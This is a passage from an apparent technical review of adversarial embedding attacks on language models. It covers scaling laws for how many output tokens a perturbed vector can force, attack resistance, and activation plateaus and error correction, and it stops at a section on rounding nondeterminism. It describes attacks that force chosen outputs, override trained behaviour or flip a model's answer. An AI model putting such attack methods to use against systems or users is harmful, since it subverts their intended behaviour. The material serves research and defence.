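The constant κ (kappa) is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that one altered embedding can control. These are the results for Pythia-1.4B:

| Altered embeddings (a) | t_max | t_max per embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | 262 | 131 |
| 3 | 403 | 134 |
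| 4 | 511 | 128 |
| 8 | 910 | 114 |

He also weakened the perturbation in two ways. In some runs he let the search change only a random fraction *f* of the coordinates. In others a single perturbation had to turn *n* different contexts into *n* different targets. With two, four and eight contexts, t_max for one embedding fell to 71, 34 and 17 tokens per context, so the total across contexts stayed between 134 and 141. The general form of the law is

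t_max = κ × f × a / n

For example, altering half the coordinates of eight embeddings to control eight contexts gives f × a / n = 0.5. The perturbation should then control about half as many tokens per context as one fully altered embedding controls in a single context.

The paper gives two values of κ for Pythia-1.4B. Runs that varied only *a* and *n* give 119.0 ± 2.9, and all twelve set-ups, including those that varied *f*, give 128.4 ± 3.7. Fort considers the values consistent, although they differ by about twice their combined error. For Pythia-160M, the paper's summary table gives 36.2 and its graph gives 31.2. The uncertainty in κ is therefore probably larger than the stated errors.

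Some models fit the law less closely. In Pythia-2.8B, the number of controlled tokens per altered embedding, summed over all contexts, fell from 183 when one embedding was used for eight contexts to 104 when eight embeddings were used for one context. In Phi-1, the number per embedding rose from 32 with one altered embedding to 51 with four. A straight line through zero summarizes the results fairly well over a wide range, but it does not describe each model exactly.

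In most of these experiments Fort altered every token in the context, so "one altered embedding" means an input one token long, with the target directly after it. To test the effect of distance, he placed unaltered random tokens between the perturbation and the target in Pythia-70M. The multiplier stayed at about 24 up to a distance of 100 tokens, then fell linearly with the logarithm of the distance, reaching about 8 at 2,000 tokens. One altered embedding at the start of a nearly full context could therefore still control several tokens at the end.

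### Attack resistance

To compare models of different sizes, Fort expressed both the perturbation and the output in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. An embedding has *d* coordinates and the computer stores each in *p* bits, so anyone who can set the whole vector controls d × p bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. One altered embedding controls κ tokens, or κ × log₂ V bits of output. Fort defines attack resistance, χ (chi), as the number of input bits needed to control one bit of output:

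χ = d × p / (κ × log₂ V)

For Pythia-70M, d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,304 and κ = 24.2:

- Input: 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits
- One output token: log₂ 50,304 = 15.62 bits
- All controlled output: 24.2 × 15.62 = 378 bits
- Attack resistance: 8,192 ÷ 378 = 21.7

If each input bit controlled one output bit, χ would be 1 and a single embedding could control about 525 tokens (8,192 ÷ 15.62).

| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
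|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

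Fort describes χ as remarkably stable across model sizes and families, at about 16 to 25, but all three models from outside the Pythia family lie above that range. The Pythia models fall within it, except for Pythia-410M at 15.0. Phi-1 has a χ of 49, nearly twice the upper figure. One altered embedding controls only a third as many tokens in Phi-1 as in Pythia-1.4B, although the two models have the same embedding size and almost the same vocabulary size.

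The value of χ also depends on how the computer stores numbers. Storing the same embeddings in 32 bits per coordinate instead of 16 would double χ even if κ did not change. Fort notes that trained models probably do not use all 16 bits, in which case part of the measured resistance comes from unused precision.

### Replacing tokens instead

Fort also replaced whole tokens in contexts of 40 random tokens on Pythia-70M. His search tried every vocabulary entry in the first position, kept the one that made the target most likely, and then moved to the next position. It needed 11.7 replaced tokens to force one random output token with 50% success, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four.

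Dividing the target length by the number of replaced tokens gives multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. Fort averages them to 0.12, which means about 8 replaced tokens for each forced output token. His average gives the most weight to the least precise estimates. The usual weighting, which gives more weight to precise estimates, would produce about 0.093, or nearly 11 replaced tokens for each forced token.

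In the same model, altering one embedding controls 24.2 output tokens, while replacing one token controls 0.12, or about 0.005 times as many. A token carries 15.62 bits and an embedding 8,192, so the ratio predicted from bits alone is about 0.002. That is too low by a factor of 2.6, which Fort considers a close match for such a simple theory. Replacing tokens was more efficient per bit. Controlling one bit of output took 8.3 bits of input with tokens and 21.7 with embeddings, a measure the paper calls χ. Fort attributes this difference to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

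The comparison comes from one model with 70 million parameters, and it depends on how well both searches worked. The token search never revised earlier positions, so a better search might need fewer tokens. That would raise the measured ratio and move it further from the prediction.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested token control in three larger models, Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. They searched for prefixes of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model output a given token next. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the passage's real next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Most of these targets were easier than Fort's because they were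 already among the models' likelier outputs, so the results neither confirm nor contradict his figure of 8.

### Counting inputs and outputs

Fort explains his results with a dimension-counting theory. Under greedy decoding a model gives each input exactly one continuation, so it divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each continuation it can produce. There are V^t possible continuations of *t* tokens, and *a* altered embeddings have 2^(dpa) possible settings. Every continuation needs at least one setting of its own. A perturbation can therefore reach all of them only if

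d × p × a ≥ t × log₂ V

This is a firm upper limit, corresponding to χ = 1, and all the perturbations Fort found stayed well below it. He hypothesizes that real models fall short of the limit by a roughly constant factor, χ. If so, κ should be proportional to *d* when precision and vocabulary size stay the same. Fort suggests that the same mismatch makes image classifiers vulnerable, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates but only ten possible labels.

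The upper limit follows from arithmetic, but the constant factor is an empirical claim, which Fort's data partly support. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B, *d* grows fivefold and κ grows 4.3-fold. But κ is lower in Pythia-2.8B than in Pythia-1.4B, which has shorter embeddings, and it varies threefold among the three models with 2,048 coordinates.

### Tests on other models

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar experiment on more models. They placed a new vector in front of the text instead of perturbing an existing embedding, and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps. They looked for the longest text in which the model predicted at least 99% of tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens. The table shows their results for random dictionary words, with χ calculated from Fort's formula at 16 bits per coordinate.

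| Model | d | Tokens from one vector | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 65 | 12.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 72 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 141 | 18.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 116 | 18.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 249 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 6.1 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 2,048 | 382 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 4.9 |

The token counts are within about a third of Fort's multipliers for three of the four Pythia models, and almost twice as high for Pythia-160M. The 99% accuracy standard is stricter, but 5,000 steps allow a longer search, so these differences in method partly offset each other. Dictionary words are also easier than random tokens, because many span several tokens and a model can partly predict the end of a word from its beginning. The values of χ in the table are therefore somewhat too low.

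The word lists were the same for every model, so they are unlikely to explain why χ varies almost fourfold. OLMo-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same embedding and vocabulary sizes, yet one vector controls 249 tokens in OLMo-1B and 139 in Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the quality of training, including the data, the amount of computation and improvements in design. The newer models in the table are easier to control, with a χ of 5 to 8, compared with 12 to 19 for the older ones.

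The experiment supports the other part of Fort's law, that control grows with the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens of book text, almost as many as its context can hold. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, slightly fewer than the 512 it reproduced from one.

In both experiments the search used the correct earlier tokens, so those tokens may have contributed to the results. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed them. Their input was one trained vector followed by repeated copies of a second, and the model had to predict every token of the target in a single pass without seeing any of it. For random words, Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters produced 256, 362 and 512 tokens at 99% accuracy. These figures rise nearly in proportion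 to embedding size, as Fort's theory predicts. But three Pythia models all produced about 90 tokens, although the largest model's embedding size was 2.7 times the smallest's. Mezentsev and Oseledets warn that 5,000 steps were often too few for the search to converge, so an incomplete search may have hidden some of the difference.

Another weakness of comparing models within a family is that those with longer embeddings usually have more parameters and often more layers. Tarasov and colleagues separated embedding size from depth by cutting models down to their first few layers and briefly retraining them. One vector could make Qwen3-8B reproduce 119 tokens of book text without error when the model had only its first layer. The figure rose to 180 with two layers, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The embedding had the same number of coordinates each time, so the increase must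 come from the layers that process it. But more layers did not always help, since SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and 335 with all 24.

The number of dimensions in the altered vectors sets an upper limit on how much of the output they can control, but it does not predict how much control they will have in a given model. An embedding with many dimensions can hold a lot of information, but later layers have to turn that information into the right tokens.

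### How far the search itself matters

Every figure for how much text a vector can control is a lower bound, because a better search might find a longer text. Kuratov and colleagues obtained 160 tokens of book text from one vector in Pythia-1.4B. Tarasov and colleagues averaged 430 tokens with the same model and collection of books, and they required every token to be right even when the model continued from its own output. They lengthened the target one token at a time and started each search from the previous solution. Writing the vector as a learned combination of a smaller set of numbers raised the result for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957.

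Fort's limit of 300 steps may have been too low for some models. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) ran similar searches of up to 3,000 steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, every search succeeded, taking an average of 147 steps for 100-character passages and 708 for 1,000-character passages, which averaged over 200 tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B, the shorter passages took 1,120 steps on average, and the search succeeded on only one of the 20 longer ones. Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens from the same model, so a failed search is weak evidence that no suitable vector exists.

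Many different vectors can produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated a search from different random starting points, the vectors they found for one text were often as different from each other as vectors for different texts. This fits the counting argument, since a model with χ well above 1 has far more input settings than continuations of the length it can produce.

### Effects beyond the target text

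A vector optimised to make a model produce one particular text can also make the model worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed an optimised vector in front of the full text of multiple-choice questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On another test, which required the model to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same position barely changed accuracy on that test, so the optimised values caused the drop, not just the presence of an unfamiliar vector. Optimised vectors can also override behaviour learned in training.

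To find where the damage arose, the researchers stopped the rest of the input from attending to the vector in selected layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the forced text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. The vector seems to redirect the model's computation in the early layers rather than supply a summary of the text that the model can use for other purposes.

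### Few vectors, but large changes

Fort put no limit on the norm of his perturbations. In the "turtle" example, the 25 changes ranged from −6.30 to +8.19 and had an L2 norm of about 17.7. By comparison, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that 90% of tokens in BERT-tiny have a neighbour whose embedding differs by no more than 0.134 in any coordinate. A change of 8 in one coordinate is about 60 times that distance, though the comparison is rough because embeddings differ in scale between models. Fort's perturbations were small in that they altered few vectors, but they could move those vectors a long way. The studies that trained a new vector had no original embedding to stay close to.

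The counting argument limits how many continuations are reachable, but not how far a vector must move to reach one, so it leaves open whether smaller changes would be enough.

Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026) did limit the size of the perturbation in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*. They used projected gradient descent to perturb every embedding in a prompt to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, within an L-infinity limit of ε. Their loss gave more weight to the first target tokens, because a model that starts a sentence as intended is more likely to finish it that way. The prompt listed three test scores (Marko 91, Milan 88 and Dusan 62) and asked who had the best result. The model named Marko before the perturbation and Milan after it, although the text of the prompt was the same.

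This example shows that the method can work on a more recent model, but the paper does not give the value of ε, and a large enough ε would hardly restrict the search. The paper also reports no success rate, and the target was a short sentence close to the model's original answer, a much easier goal than hundreds of random tokens. Neither this paper nor the other studies that limit the norm test Fort's scaling law. Testing it under such a limit would mean setting ε as a fraction of the average embedding length, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, and measuring how t_max grows with ε.

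## Why do most small changes do almost nothing?

A perturbation in a random direction usually has little effect until it is quite large, although a gradient search can find a vector that makes the model output hundreds of chosen tokens. Activations computed from real text tend to lie in activation plateaus, regions where moving the activation barely changes the output. At the edge of a plateau, a little more movement changes the output abruptly. These plateaus are different from the flat stretches caused by numerical rounding.

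### Rotating an activation

To look for a plateau, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and, at an early layer, replaces the activation at the last token position with a slightly different vector. The remaining layers then run as usual. The researcher measures how much a late activation or the output probabilities change compared with an unperturbed run.

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes its length as well as its direction. To separate the two, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation a by an angle α and keep its length:

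new activation = cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × u

Here ‖a‖ is the L2 norm of a, and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. They obtain u by taking the direction they want to test and removing the part that lies along a. A rotation by α moves the activation a distance of 2 × sin(α/2) × ‖a‖. A rotation of 6° moves it by about a tenth of its length, the largest limit Xhonneux and colleagues set for embeddings. A rotation of 40° moves it by 68% of its length.

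Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-2-small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It is usually measured in nats. If a model gives two tokens 50% each and a perturbation changes this to 65% and 35%, the KL divergence is about 0.05 nats. A change to 90% and 10% gives about 0.5 nats.

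For activations that GPT-2 had computed from web text, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, and then climbed. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution showed no such plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, with 1,000 perturbations for each kind of starting point. They also built more realistic artificial activations from the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, matching how often the directions occur and the angles between them. Real activations still had the flattest plateaus.

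Heimersheim and Mendel were testing the prediction that a network using superposition over many layers would have to remove the interference between features before it builds up. This error correction should show up as a plateau.

A commenter on the report objected that the results should appear even without superposition. The right continuation of a text rarely depends on tiny variations in the input, so a model that behaves correctly must give stable outputs near the activations of real text. Training does not require the same stability near artificial activations. If the model also reads each piece of information along its own direction, a random perturbation barely changes any single reading. Heimersheim agreed that his data did not point specifically to superposition. He replied that correct behavior is a reason to expect plateaus but does not explain how the layers produce them, and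 that some form of error correction still seemed necessary.

### Boundaries that form during training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When they did this in Qwen2-0.5B with "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words followed by "in", the output at first stayed close to the first prompt's, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For a sentence about a dusty book that ended in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

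Janiak and colleagues concluded that prompts with different meanings occupy different "stable regions" and that similar prompts share one. The example pairs also differ in grammar, since "very" and "in" are usually followed by different kinds of words, so the regions may depend on the model's next-word predictions as much as on the text's meaning. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

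There is clearer evidence that plateaus depend on training. The researchers tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages. In untrained OLMo models, the output changed almost steadily along the path between passages, so the network's design is not enough to produce plateaus. The jump appeared during training and grew sharper as training continued. It was also sharper in larger models.

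These stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces into which ReLU units divide a network's input space. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units switched sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotation instead of straight lines. Neither study explains the difference.

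### How the layers flatten a disturbance

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) attribute the correction mainly to the feed-forward parts of the layers, citing their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025). Shinkle and Heimersheim took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from one text's value to the other's, and recorded every later layer. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper.

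They then held the output of one component constant along the whole path. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect, while fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without the usual normalization step had almost the same plateaus, so the step is not essential. The feed-forward components were also most sensitive to their input at the boundary.

A made-up example shows how a weak effect in each layer can add up. Suppose 0 and 1 stand for two real activations, and each layer moves a point at position s between them to 3s² − 2s³. This rule pulls points gently towards the nearer end.

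| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.997 |

The disturbance that starts at 0.2 almost vanishes after three layers. The points at 0.4 and 0.6 start 0.2 apart and end 0.6 apart because the boundary lies between them.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* describes a test that directly followed a disturbance through the layers of ten instruction-tuned models. At one early layer, the researcher scrambled the part of the activation that lies in the few directions along which prompts differ most, turning it by about 102° on average. By the second-to-last layer, that part was within 2° of its normal orientation in all seven dense models. Recovery was weaker in Mixtral and GPT-OSS 120B, which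 send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward parts. With more varied prompts, GPT-OSS 120B was still off by about 30°. Some of the recovery may be dilution, since later layers keep adding to the residual stream and an early disturbance becomes a smaller share of the total.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to various points in a two-dimensional plane. It tended to return towards its usual path when moved at layers 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far away when moved at layer 0 or 31. The experiment covered one short prompt and two of the 4,096 dimensions, so the rest of the activation may have behaved differently.

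One possible mechanism is that a layer partly counteracts what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found this in five of seven major open model families, and the strength of the correction depends on the earlier layer's output. The paper proposes that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer filters out the unsuitable ones. Layers could remove a disturbance in the same way, although the finding concerns ordinary text.

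Some trace of a disturbance can survive the correction even when the model still answers correctly. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models read two sentences while researchers added noise to the activations of one of them. The models answered easy questions about the sentences perfectly until the noise passed a threshold. Over a range of strengths below that threshold, they could also tell which sentence contained the noise.

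### The first evidence on sensitive directions

If a model corrects errors but preserves features, a perturbation along a feature should reach the edge of the plateau sooner than one in an arbitrary direction. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Heimersheim and Mendel instead moved an activation towards another real activation, reasoning that the difference between two real activations consists of features. The output changed sooner than when they moved it towards an artificial activation.

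Giglemiani and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2-small, where activations typically had a norm of about 56. On average, the steepest change came at a perturbation length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards artificial ones.

The comparison had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Moving a fraction s of the way from the original activation x to a target gives

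x + s × (target − x) = (1 − s) × x + s × target

The perturbation adds some of the target but also removes some of x, which weakens everything the model had stored in x, so comparing it with directions that do not remove x is unfair. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂, which leaves x out. They made one version from real activations and one from artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation.

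They tested these baselines on about 2 million tokens. Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than directions that did not. Without the subtraction, real and artificial activations had almost the same effect, so most of the apparent sensitivity to features had come from weakening the original activation. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions. The new curves still tended to begin with a plateau.

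The corrected baselines still had a stronger effect than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and uniform draws don't reflect this. Comparison with uniform draws had also made the errors of sparse autoencoders look strangely harmful. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a uniform random change of the same length, but at layer 6 it had nearly the same effect as the corrected baseline.

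### Comparing single features with mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a more specific test in June 2026. Interference is spread thinly over many features, while a signal is strong along a few. A network that suppresses interference and keeps the signal should therefore react more to a perturbation along one feature than to an equally long perturbation split between two. They call this feature-specific error correction.

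In their main experiments, they rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, in L2 distance. They took the median distance over 30 five-token prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest median distance each direction could produce alone and set the threshold at half the smaller one. Rotating by a given angle removes the same share of the original activation in every direction, so this method avoids the flaw in the early baselines.

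To mix two directions u₁ and u₂ at right angles to each other, they used

u = cos φ × u₁ + sin φ × u₂

The mixing angle φ is 0° for u₁ alone, 45° for an even mixture and 90° for u₂ alone. They measured the plateau-breaking angle α for many values of φ and fitted the results with one number, p:

(sin α × cos φ ÷ sin α₁)^p + (sin α × sin φ ÷ sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions on their own. Dividing by their sines keeps p from depending on how sensitive one direction is relative to the other. The two terms in brackets trace a curve called a superellipse, which is a circle when p is 2 and bulges towards a square as p increases.

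Suppose that u₁ and u₂ each break the plateau at 30°. The exponent then determines how far the activation must rotate towards an even mixture:

| Exponent p | Plateau-breaking angle of the even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 2.4 | 32.0° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| No upper limit | 45.0° |

In the last case each direction has its own independent threshold, and the plateau breaks only when the perturbation passes one of them.

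### Why an exponent of 2 means no preference

The formula comes from a model in which the response to a perturbation depends on the sum

w₁ × |c₁|^p + w₂ × |c₂|^p + …

where c₁ is the component of the perturbation along the first direction and w₁ is the network's sensitivity to that direction. Take a perturbation of length 1 and equal sensitivities of 1. If the perturbation lies entirely along one direction, the sum is 1. An even mixture has two components of 0.707, so the sum is 2 × 0.707^p. This is 1 when p is 2, about 0.90 when p is 2.3, and 0.5 when p is 4.

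With an exponent of 2, the sum equals the squared length of the perturbation, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the response depends on the perturbation's length and not on its direction.

A network with an exponent of 2 would not favor its features even if it were more sensitive to some than to others. A sum of squares in n dimensions has at most n independent axes, each with its own sensitivity, but superposition means there are more features than dimensions. An even mixture of two very sensitive features would also produce a stronger response than a less sensitive feature alone. An exponent above 2 removes these restrictions.

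### What the exponents were

For a direction representing wealth and a direction representing gender, the fitted exponent in Gemma-2-9B was 2.40, and the measured points lay within about 1.2% of the curve on average. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then tested six kinds of direction in the same model:

| Direction | How they obtained it | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.30 |
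| Sparse autoencoder | Learned directions that were most active on web text | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions that move a late layer as far as possible | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between 30 pairs of unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | The directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | Drawn uniformly from all directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

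The contrastive set contained 33 directions for concepts such as tense, sentiment, natural languages and programming languages. Only the 318 pairs that overlapped little were kept. The random differences are the most useful comparison, because they average real activations in the same way but lack a shared concept. Their exponent was almost exactly 2, so the averaging alone doesn't explain the contrastive directions' higher exponent. Of the three results above 2, MELBO's is the least secure, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42 for the mean.

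As the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. Contrastive directions also gave exponents of about 2.3 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across different layers, thresholds and measurements.

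The preference is consistent but slight. If the directions are equally sensitive and the exponent is 2.3, the perturbation's component at right angles to the activation must be only 4.6% longer for an even mixture of two directions than for a single direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true exponent is higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this with a toy network of 1,024 units that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features. The network's true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, much like the language models.

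The toy network was bound to favor its features to some extent, because its units cube their responses and so shrink small inputs to almost nothing. The network is good evidence that the method can detect feature-specific error correction, but not that language models work the same way. The researchers also accept that plateaus might reflect some other learned robustness. For example, real activations might lie near a curved surface of fewer dimensions, with the layers pushing stray activations back onto it. The higher exponent for contrastive directions would still need an explanation.

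A high exponent does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for the directions with the highest exponents, and some of those they found did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later reported applying the test in Qwen3.6-27B to "J-lens" directions, which come from a paper by the AI company Anthropic. He concluded that the model's error correction does not favor these directions and that they do not match the model's features. His conclusion depends on the test working for a new kind of direction, but researchers can check the test directly against known features only in the toy network.

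### Separate basins for separate texts

Finlayson and colleagues studied the regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle around the origin that passed through two activations, sent every point on it through several layers, and measured how much neighboring points spread apart. Real activations lay in basins, where neighboring points spread relatively little. A barrier where points spread much more usually lay between two real activations.

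Artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones also lay in basins, but pairs of them tended to share a basin with no barrier between them, while real activations had basins of their own. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In these newer models, low sensitivity alone does not distinguish real activations from artificial ones, although it seemed to in GPT-2.

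In Llama 3.1, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text each had their own basin. To test whether these basins affect behavior, the researchers added a vector that moves activations from English towards Chinese. With a fixed strength, tuned in advance on other text, 8.2% of the predicted tokens on new web text were in a script other than Chinese. Choosing the strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighboring basin reduced this to 6.6%. The best possible strength for each activation would have reduced it to 3.9%. The improvement from using the basin's location is modest, but it suggests that the boundaries between basins affect the model's output.

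### Small changes in thousands of directions

A perturbation can also have a sizeable effect without changing any one direction much. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (August 2026) compares two interventions at the same early layer. One halved the activation's components in thousands of directions that each have little to do with the next token. The other completely scrambled the activation in about four directions along which prompts differ strongly. The average KL divergence was 0.047 nats for the first and 0.052 nats for the second. Each is roughly equivalent to a shift from 50–50 to 65–35 between two tokens.

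Halving thousands of components is a large perturbation in total, but its effect was modest for its size. A third intervention scrambled the direction of the same large part of the activation while keeping its length. Its effect was 2.85 nats, about 60 times that of halving. A large change in length therefore affected the models far less than a large change in direction, perhaps partly because each layer rescales its input.

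Even the scrambling seldom produced nonsense. In a test of longer outputs on 84 prompts, it changed 94% of the models' answers, but most of the altered answers were still coherent, and about 2.5% were outright failures. Finlayson and colleagues' basins could explain this, since an activation pushed out of one basin may settle in another that also leads to sensible text.

### How a plateau can have a nearby edge

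Plateaus and adversarial examples can coexist because a plateau can be wide in almost every direction and narrow in a few. Suppose the nearest edge of a plateau is a flat boundary at distance h from the activation. A perturbation at an angle θ to the shortest path has to travel h ÷ cos θ to reach it. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest path is typically about 1/√n in size. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and a perturbation in one of the other directions typically has to travel about √n × h to reach it.

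GPT-2-small's activations have 768 dimensions, so √n is about 28. Its plateaus extended to about 40° in random directions, or 68% of the activation's length. If the plateau had one flat edge, that edge could lie only 2.5% of the activation's length away along the shortest path. The plateau experiments did not measure the shortest distance, and this figure is only an illustration, because a real plateau has many edges, probably curved. The same factor of √n separates chosen signs from random signs in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

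Measured sensitivity varies widely with direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried to use one threshold for all directions but abandoned this because the largest KL divergence a direction could produce differed by a factor of up to about 70. The least responsive directions never reached the threshold, and the most responsive ones crossed it at very small angles.

Most of these experiments also changed the activation at only one token position, whereas someone searching for an adversarial example can change many. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, perturbed every embedding in the prompt at once. A wide plateau under random noise at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand a chosen perturbation of the whole input.

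## Can rounding error alone change an answer?

Every run of a language model contains unintended perturbations, because the computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. They are tiny compared with the rotations that an activation plateau absorbs. But they can still change the next token when the two leading candidates are nearly tied, and the new token can lead to a different answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

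Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Three formats are common in language models, as Yuan, Li and colleagues explain in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). Float32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one, float16 keeps 10, and bfloat16, which is often used to run models, keeps 7. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart in float32, 0.00098 in float16 and 0.0078 in bfloat16.

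Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next bfloat16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In float32, both orders give the same total.

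Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes differing outputs in ordinary text generation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the rounding, so a request's logits depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. The paper rejects the common explanation that outputs differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, since a GPU that repeats exactly the same calculation gets exactly the same result.

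Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. Starting at the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

### How often rounding changes a token

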